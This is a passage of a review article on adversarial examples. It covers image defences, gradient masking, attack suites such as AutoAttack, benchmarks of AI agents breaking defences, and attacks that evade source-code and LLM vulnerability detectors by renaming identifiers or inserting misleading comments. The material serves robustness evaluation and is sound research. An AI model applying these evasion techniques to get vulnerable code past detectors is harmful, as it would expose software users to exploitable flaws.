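# Defences against adversarial examples: six families, how they fail, and how they transfer to source-code classifiers

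## Adversarial examples and the six families of defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained classifier mislabels it, even though the correct label has not changed. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda with noise too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon.

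*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the idea of adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past simple filters by editing the messages. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term around 2014, after finding that deep neural networks fail under far smaller changes than expected. Defences followed quickly, as did attacks on them. Nearly all of this work concerns images, so the definitions below refer to pixels. An attacker targeting a source-code classifier instead renames variables or restructures a program without changing what it does, so some of the definitions have to be reworked for code.

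### Budgets and attackers

Let f be the classifier and x an input that f correctly labels y. An adversarial example is an input x + δ with

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. The changed image must also be valid, so every pixel value must stay within its normal range. This attack is untargeted because it succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

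Much depends on how one measures size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and it leaves the attacker free to concentrate the change or spread it. On a small image of 3,072 values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, an attack that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The same length would also pay for switching three of those values from fully off to fully on. (A third measure, ℓ0, counts the altered pixels.)

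The formula leaves out one part of the definition, that the correct label must stay the same. Researchers instead choose a budget ε small enough that nobody looking at the picture would relabel it. This substitute is convenient, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use a more general form that specifies the set of changes the attacker may make. This form also applies to program text, where distance in pixel steps means nothing.

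A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what he knows about the classifier and its defence. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the network's weights, so he can compute gradients, which measure how the classifier's loss (a number for how wrong its output is) responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks by what the attacker gets back. Score-based attacks use the classifier's scores for the classes, and decision-based attacks use only its final label. Transfer-based attacks never query the target classifier; the attacker builds the adversarial example on a stand-in model of his own and hopes that it also fools the target.

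All these attackers face a finished classifier. Tampering with its training data is a different problem with its own literature.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier, the simplest kind. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and decides between two classes by whether the total, called the score, is above or below a threshold.

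Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ, where w is the list of weights. An attacker who wants the score to fall should lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one, each by the full budget. In symbols, δ = −ε·sign(w). The score then drops by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|).

If the weights average 0.01 in absolute size, the sum in brackets is 30.72. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the score moves by 0.96, although each value contributes only about 0.0003 on average. Any image whose score was less than 0.96 above the threshold can therefore be pushed below it. If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, an image that the classifier rated 70 per cent likely to be a cat drops to 47 per cent.

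In this formula, the shift grows with the number of input values, so an attacker can produce a larger shift in a larger image without changing any pixel more. The shift also depends heavily on the direction of the changes. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker picks the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than when all the changes push the same way. This is why a classifier can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still be vulnerable to attack. It is also why training on random noise gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on randomly perturbed digits, it still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of their adversarial digits.

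Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the attacker shifts the score most by moving the input along w, and the shift is ε times the Euclidean length of w.

### From one step to many

A deep network is not linear, but close to a given input one can approximate its loss by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Applying the recipe above to that approximation gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

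L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack changes every pixel value by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and it needs only one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A shallow classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered digits, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A change this large is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

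The single step relies on the linear approximation across the whole budget, where it may no longer be any good. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) ).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each value to within ε of its value in the original image. Attackers usually repeat the run from several random starting points inside the budget.

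Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This assumes that the gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples. A defence can hide or corrupt them without removing the model's errors, a fault known as gradient masking. Testers now also use adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence, and a fixed suite of attacks called AutoAttack.

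PGD almost always succeeds against an undefended network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labelled correctly, was 94.1 per cent. Its robust accuracy, the share it still labelled correctly under attack, was 3.7 per cent against 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 3/255, and 0.7 per cent at 8/255. The attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors, was about 99 per cent at 8/255.

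Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the size of δ plus a constant times a penalty. The penalty is the amount by which the highest logit (raw class score) among the other classes exceeds the logit of the class the attacker wants. The attack therefore searches for the nearest error at any distance, whereas PGD searches for an error within a fixed budget. The parameter κ sets the margin by which the wrong class must lead before the search stops.

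A successful attack with either method proves that the classifier is vulnerable at that budget, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner point out that attacks can therefore give only an upper bound on robustness, and that a lower bound requires a proof.

### Transfer between models

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, even when the two have different architectures or were trained on different data. Because of this transferability, a black-box attacker who can query a system can train a substitute for it, craft adversarial examples with full knowledge of the substitute, and use them against the original system. Carlini and Wagner therefore regard the white-box assumption as realistic.

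How often adversarial examples made on one network fool another varies a great deal. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with a fairly large perturbation budget of 16/255, and tried them on other networks. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which has a quite different design.

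| Attack, made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| The same, iterated | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| GRA, a stronger transfer attack | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 |

The iterated attack is nearly perfect on the model it was made for but transfers worse than the single-step attack, presumably because the extra steps exploit quirks of that one model. A defender who measures transfer with plain iterated attacks will therefore underestimate the risk. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Carlini and Wagner's examples transfer better as κ rises. Transfer also depends on the stand-in model used to make the examples. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa trained 36 image models for *Defense That Attacks* (2025) and found that perturbations made on adversarially trained models transfer better than those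 made on ordinary ones.

### Why such inputs exist

There is no agreed explanation, and any candidate has to account for transfer as well as for the errors themselves.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity, arguing that networks that are easy to train behave almost linearly, so the arithmetic of the 3,072 weights applies to them too. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, which would explain why the same perturbations work on them. In one test, on adversarial digits that both a deep network and a simple linear classifier got wrong, the two gave the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time.

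Measurements contradict the strict form of this account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measures where a network's behaviour bends between an image and its adversarial version. The two images lie in different linear regions, and there are more bends in the attack direction than in a random one. Yet Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost in a straight line along the path from the original to the adversarial image, with a correlation above 0.9. These results are compatible because the logit can bend slightly many times and still rise roughly in a straight line, and the arithmetic requires only approximate linearity.

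In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise from the data. Images, they say, contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label but that people do not use and a small perturbation can reverse. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a random class, and perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a dog marked "ship" and a frog marked "truck". A new network trained on this set classified 63.3 per cent of unmodified test images correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. When they gave every image of one class the same wrong label,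 so that the visible content consistently indicated the wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The perturbations must have carried information about the classes, because nothing else in the images could have taught the network to classify ordinary images correctly. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim to have found the only cause. Preetum Nakkiran had already constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns almost nothing useful, and Crawford and colleagues measured how common such "bugs" are. They trained four more copies of the same network from different random starts and checked whether each perturbation also changed the copies' output. At a budget of 3/255, 39.6 per cent of the successful attacks barely affected the copies, which points to a blind spot particular to that network. At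 8/255 the share was 0.2 per cent, so almost every successful attack on that network exploited something it shared with the copies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection, that a pattern counts as a feature only if a network can also learn good general-purpose representations from it.

A more recent proposal is that adversarial examples can arise from overlap between the features a network stores. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and small changes to several of them can alter another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could control the overlap. PGD found almost exactly the perturbations that the feature geometry predicted, and transfer between models rose from 5 to 98 per cent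 as their geometries converged. They regard overlap as sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, so their account is compatible with the others.

The experiment with the relabelled images seems the strongest single piece of evidence here. If attacks mostly exploit patterns that help on ordinary images, a defence that stops the classifier from using those patterns may well reduce its clean accuracy.

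### The six families

Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, surveyed work published before November 2017 and sorted the defences into six families. They called three reactive, because the defender applies them to an existing network, and three proactive, because they make the network harder to fool before an attack.

The reactive families are detection, input reconstruction and network verification. Detection adds a test, often a second classifier, meant to identify adversarial inputs so that the system can reject them. Input reconstruction cleans each input before classification, for instance by passing it through a network trained to remove perturbations. Network verification checks mathematically whether the network has a stated property, typically that no change within the budget alters the label of a given input.

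Among the proactive defences, distillation trains a second network on the softened class probabilities from a first, to make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. Classifier robustifying changes the model's design, for example by adding components that output high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

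Network verification checks whether a network has a given property, whereas detection uses an extra classifier to spot attacks. The two are easy to confuse in the survey by Yuan and colleagues, who file both under "reactive" and recommend verification because it "may detect the new unseen attacks". But verification doesn't inspect incoming inputs for tampering. Their main example is Reluplex, a tool that turns the network and the property into a set of constraints and passes them to a solver. For a given input, the solver either finds a variation within the budget that receives a different label, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists. Such a proof is a certificate that holds for the original input and that budget against every attack, known or not. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and Reluplex could handle networks of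 only several hundred nodes.

The six families are a way of grouping defences, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. The defence MagNet, for instance, first tries to detect adversarial inputs and then reconstructs the inputs that pass its detector. A later method, which proves robustness by voting over noisy copies of the input, does not fit neatly into any of the families.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that almost all the defences they surveyed were effective "only for part of attacks" and tended to fail against strong or unfamiliar ones. The results available at the time support this. Carlini and Wagner had beaten most of the detectors in the survey by slightly changing their attack's loss function, and had found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. Warren He and colleagues reported in 2017 that combining several weak defences did not make a strong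 one. Verification is an exception, because a proof does not depend on which attacks anyone has thought of, but in 2017 it worked only for networks too small to be of much use.

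## How a defence is tested, and why many published ones failed

Anyone who proposes a defence without a proof has to test it by attacking it, and the robust accuracy they measure is only as trustworthy as the attack. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors. This was an early example in a series of re-evaluations in which researchers attacked published defences harder than the inventors had, and usually found little robustness left. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle of defences proposed and then broken.

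### Gradient masking

PGD needs a gradient to follow. A simple example of gradient masking is a defence that rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before classification. A very small change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient with respect to the original pixel is zero. PGD then has no direction to step in and fails on every image. But a change of 8/255 still moves roughly one value in five to the next level, and the network that receives the rounded values is as easy to fool as before.

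*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design masks gradients, and a remedy for each.

Rounding gives a shattered gradient, one that is missing or wrong because some step is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended classifier unchanged on the forward pass, and swaps the troublesome step for a smooth function close to it only when computing the gradient. Many defences put a preprocessor g in front of the classifier f, and g is meant to return nearly the same picture. The simplest substitute for it is then no change at all:

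∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

In the rounding example, the attacker rounds the image, computes the gradient at the rounded image, and applies it to the unrounded one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps. The attack works far worse if the attacker also uses the substitute on the forward pass, presumably because the attacker is then optimising against a different classifier.

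Defences that act at random, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount, produce stochastic gradients. A gradient computed for one random draw says little about the next. The attacker therefore averages over k draws t₁, …, tₖ at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT):

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · (∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₖ(x))).

Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that randomly switches off neurons.

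Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that run a long loop on each input. Over 100 passes, scaling the gradient by 0.9 each time shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while scaling it by 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times larger. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop, g, by reparameterising the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop doesn't change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z.

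### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine methods accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, and four of those kept no robust accuracy. A detector that measures how an input relates to its neighbours kept 5 per cent. PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, kept 9 per cent, though its paper claimed 46. Defense-GAN, a similar method tested on handwritten digits, kept 55 per cent because its imprecise clean-up step disturbed the attack.

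The random-resizing defence had a reported accuracy of 32.8 per cent under its inventors' strongest attack. They had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced the accuracy to zero. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80 per cent, which BPDA reduced to 30. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47 per cent at the same perturbation budget. The only other method whose claims survived was a variant of adversarial training that takes less compute, with 15 per cent at about half that perturbation budget.

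By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack designed by its inventors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from the leading conferences and circumvented them all using only known tools. The table gives six of the results on CIFAR-10 as robust accuracy (%). The budget is about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

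| Defence | Original test | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All (each layer keeps only its largest activations), with adversarial training | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Error-correcting codes (each network learns a different split of the classes) | 57 | under 5 |
| Diverse ensemble (training penalises networks for agreeing) | 48.4 | 0 |
| ME-Net (drops pixels at random and rebuilds the image), with adversarial training | 50 | 32 |
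| Mixup inference (averages over blends with other images), on an adversarially trained network | about 57 | 43.9 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one robust detector per class), generative version | 55 | 37 |

Two more image classifiers in the set ended with accuracies of 1.5 per cent and under 0.5 per cent. A detector that was claimed to catch 71.4 per cent of adversarial examples caught none of the new ones. A speech-recognition defence raised the median change an attacker needed only from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536.

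Where a defence in the table keeps much of its accuracy, adversarial training is probably the reason. The network used with Mixup inference scored 42.5 per cent without Mixup inference, and ME-Net scored below the 40 per cent or more that the same architecture reaches with adversarial training alone. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the attack used in training. An added component can make the result worse if it severely weakens that attack, because the network then learns little about resisting stronger ones.

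### How the original tests went wrong

Some tests stopped the attack before it had finished. The diverse ensemble was first tested with ten steps of PGD, which left it with 48 per cent accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size and got 26 per cent, then 20 per cent with 50 steps and 10 per cent with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Running the attack from three different starting points lowered accuracy to 7 per cent. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, fooled the ensemble on all the remaining images. The original test had included several attacks, but most were similar to PGD and failed for the same reason.

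Other tests left out part of the defence. One defence compresses each image by keeping only its largest frequency components. Its inventors made adversarial examples for the unprotected classifier and checked whether compression repaired them, which tests the defence only against an attacker who does not know about the compression. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the attack, they had to alter a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

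Attacking only part of a defence can also work better than attacking all of it, if the attacker chooses the right part. One defence built on generative models combined four terms into each class's score, and attacks on the whole score did poorly. Only one of the terms differed much between classes, and using PGD against that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5 per cent.

A subtler fault is to attack with a loss function that can rise without bringing the attacker closer to success. In one version of asymmetrical adversarial training, a base classifier picks a class and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the image. The attack in the original evaluation raised the highest score among the wrong-class detectors, although only the predicted class's detector decides whether the image is accepted. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, robust accuracy fell from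 30 to 11 per cent.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, can also fail for numerical reasons. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In one defence, the top logit was near 0 and the others were near −200. Softmax gives a class whose logit is 200 below the top a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient of the loss vanishes too. Dividing all the logits by a constant shrinks the gap without changing the predicted class, and this lowered the measured accuracy under attack from 24 to 18 per cent. An attack that steered the network's internal features directly towards those of each wrong class lowered it to under 0.5 per cent.

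### Warning signs

Several of these faults show up in a defence's own published numbers. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more to work with.
- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on fewer than 100 per cent of images.
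- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.

In the inventors' own tests of thermometer encoding, a black-box attack did better than a white-box one, which is a warning sign. Adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, while the white-box attack left it at 80 per cent. The error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40 per cent at a budget of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A competent attack would have reduced that to at most 10 per cent, because this budget lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, and a classifier can then do no better than chance on ten equally common classes.

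A defence can show none of the five signs and still be masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had come to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

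### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) aimed only for a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if none of them makes the model misclassify it.

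Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

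DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so inflating the logits does not weaken this loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted form that tries nine wrong classes in turn. Across 43 defended models, average robust accuracy was 54.8 per cent under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy, 54.0 per cent under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.5 per cent under Auto-PGD with the new loss. Changing the loss therefore strengthened the attack much more than changing the step size did.

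The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that alters random square patches, keeps the changes that bring the input closer to being misclassified, and uses up to 5,000 queries. Because it needs no gradient, it can expose gradient masking that defeats the other three.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. According to the summary in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one of the 49 deterministic defences. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. The suite is still used, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which credits its popularity to its fixed settings and varied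 attacks.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, made AutoAttack the standard robustness test for image classifiers. In 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate of its robust accuracy, which is lower where another attack has found more errors.

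The leaderboard's entry rules exclude models whose gradient with respect to the input is zero, randomised models, and models that run an optimisation on each input at test time. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences of the last kind, which clean the input or adjust the network before classifying. The reported robustness of all nine was too high. It fell from 69.7 to 33.7 per cent for one defence and from 51.0 to 3.7 per cent for another, which took 518 times as long per image as the network it protected. Four of the nine made an already robust network slightly weaker.

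One of those four defences shows how AutoAttack can mislead when testers use it in a setting it wasn't designed for. The defence's inventors ran AutoAttack on the underlying network, then tested the full defence on the resulting images. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it finds no adversarial example, and the underlying network was already fairly robust, so most of the images were unaltered. The defence scored 60.9 per cent on them. When Croce and colleagues instead ran Auto-PGD on every image and tested the defence on the results, it scored 52.2 per cent, below the 53.9 per cent that the network scored without the defence.

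Tests of randomised defences can overstate or understate robustness. An attack that follows the gradient of a single random draw is too weak, so the defence looks better than it is. A test can also make the defence look worse than it is by counting chance mistakes as successful attacks. The generative classifier in the 2020 set misread 5 to 10 per cent of unaltered digits on any one try, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier misread it. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, lists the use of too few random draws as a recurring fault in the field, with image purification by diffusion models as the main case, and proposes at least 50 draws per test.

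AutoAttack isn't a definitive test of ordinary deterministic models either. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

### Can language models do the attacking?

If adapting the attack to each defence is the hard part, a capable AI agent might be able to do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) is a benchmark for measuring this. The team searched a decade of papers for image defences whose code still ran, and collected 51 implementations from 46 papers. The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them falls below half its clean accuracy.

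The best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, beat 11 of the 51 real defences (21 per cent). An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 13 per cent of them, but 75 per cent of a set of 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises. Much of the difficulty came from the code. The 3.7 agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. A one-step attack then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. No model beat any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. When a gradient existed but did not give a useful direction for the attack, the agent never found the remedy.

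These numbers were soon out of date. In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 beat 30 per cent of the real defences, and that an ensemble of agents beat 37 per cent of them and 87 per cent of the exercises. The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so none of these figures indicates what a 2026 model would score. In work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes an AI agent that devised better attack algorithms than the existing human-designed ones, and argues that every new defence should at minimum have to withstand such an agent.

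### Adaptive tests for code models

Defences for source-code classifiers have faced fewer tests of this kind. A common procedure is to generate adversarial programs, retrain the classifier on them, and report how much better it does on examples from the same attack. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), which introduced a renaming attack called ALERT, reports that retraining raised accuracy on ALERT's examples by 88 per cent for one model and 92 per cent for another. Such a gain is evidence of robustness only if the attack generates new examples against the retrained model, because otherwise the model may just have learned to handle the old ones.

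*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) takes a language model that flags vulnerable functions, retrains it on five kinds of adversarial edit, and then optimises new attack strings against the retrained model. The success rate of attacks hidden in comments fell from 42 to 0.2 per cent, but the rate for attacks that replaced identifiers rose from 43 to 90 per cent. A test with the old strings could have missed that rise. *ALIBI* (2026) uses a method that needs no gradient, in which a language model writes misleading comments and refines them adaptively against four vulnerability detectors. Its 184 coding tasks are also used to test countermeasures.

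A white-box attacker on code has a problem that the image attacker does not. The classifier splits a program into tokens and looks up a vector for each, and the gradient exists only for those vectors. A small step along it lands between tokens, on a vector that stands for no piece of text. Attackers can still use the gradient to shortlist names. If a variable called a appears at several positions i, and gᵢ is the gradient at each, then renaming it to b changes the loss by roughly

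Σᵢ (e_b − e_a) · gᵢ,

where e_a and e_b are the two names' vectors (assuming each name is a single token). The sum is needed because a renaming has to change every occurrence at once. Since the jump from one name to another is large, the estimate is crude, and the attacker has to run the classifier on the best candidates and keep whichever really raises the loss. Earlier attacks on code models adapted the fast gradient sign method and PGD to choose variable names, as *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) recounts.

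A sound adaptive test would run every candidate through the complete defence, including any step that strips comments or reformats the code. It would check that each altered program still compiles and behaves as before, and it would keep adding candidates and queries until the success rate stopped rising. It should also include a purely query-based search alongside the gradient-guided one, for the same reason that AutoAttack includes Square Attack.

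Most of the warning signs carry over to source-code classifiers, but the one about unlimited budgets doesn't. An attacker who can change pixels without limit can erase a picture, whereas one who can rename everything in a program still leaves its structure intact. If a classifier first replaces every identifier the attacker may rename with a standard placeholder, assigned by order of appearance, it gives the same answer under every such renaming. An attack success rate of zero would then reflect real robustness to renaming.

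## Source-code classifiers and edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged

A source-code classifier assigns a label to a piece of program text. In defect detection, the text is usually a single function and the label is "defective" or "not defective". In clone detection, the classifier predicts whether two pieces of code do the same job. In authorship attribution, it predicts which programmer most probably wrote a file, and in method naming, it predicts a suitable name for a function from its body.

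Defect detection shows most clearly why someone would attack such a classifier. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that runs a vulnerability detector on every proposed change. Someone who can make the detector pass a vulnerable function can get that function into the product.

### From program text to vectors

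A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It splits names missing from that vocabulary into smaller tokens, so index2dict becomes "index", "2" and "dict". The network looks up a vector for each token, mixes the vectors over many layers, and computes its logits from the result. CodeBERT, a frequent target of attacks, works this way. Its developers trained it to fill in hidden tokens in a large body of code, and other researchers fine-tune it for tasks such as defect detection.

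Some models also take the program's structure as input. A parser can turn the text into a syntax tree, in which a loop is a node with its condition and its body as branches. A control-flow graph records which statement can run after which, and a data-flow graph records where each variable's value comes from. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) gives an example model for each structure: code2seq takes syntax trees, DGCNN takes control-flow graphs, and GraphCodeBERT takes data-flow graphs.

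A classifier's input format determines which edits can affect it. A parser discards most line breaks when it builds the syntax tree, but keeps names at the leaves. Turning a for loop into a while loop changes the tree but barely changes the control-flow graph. GraphCodeBERT takes tokens as well as a data-flow graph, so renaming still affects it.

### Four kinds of edit

An edit leaves a program's behaviour unchanged if the versions before and after it are equivalent. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts two versions of a codebase as equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same exception and have the same effects on the outside world. If one version halts, so must the other.

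| Edit | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming an identifier | total becomes t7 | Another variable already has the new name |
| Inserting code that never runs | a block under a condition that is always false | The program inspects its own structure and finds the addition |
| Rewriting a loop or condition | a for loop becomes a while loop | A "continue" statement now skips the step that advances the counter |
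| Reformatting | new line breaks or indentation | In Python, indentation is part of the syntax |

*A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2022) divided such edits more finely, into 27 types for Java and 24 for Python, and measured their effect on code completion, summarisation and search. Renaming and inserting or deleting statements reduced performance the most. Models given syntax trees as well as tokens were more robust to most of the edits than models given only tokens.

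Edits that look harmless can still change a program's behaviour. Mahmud and colleagues describe a rewritten loop that calls Python's built-in function `next`, which breaks if the module defines its own `next`. Swapping `a + b` for `b + a` is safe for numbers but not for strings, because `+` joins strings in order. These cases are rare, but one rewritten repository can contain thousands of edits. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so researchers use tests instead. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 edits throughout three large projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same results as before. This is good evidence that the edits preserve the behaviour the tests cover, but not behaviour outside them.

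### A worked example: av_fft_init

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows a successful renaming attack on a short C function that prepares a Fourier transform in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The comments here were added to explain the code.

```c
FFTContext *av_fft_init(int nbits, int inverse)   // size and direction
{
    FFTContext *s = av_malloc(sizeof(*s));        // reserve memory, contents not set
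    if (s && ff_fft_init(s, nbits, inverse))      // set it up; non-zero means failure
        av_freep(&s);                             // after a failure, release the memory
    return s;
}
```

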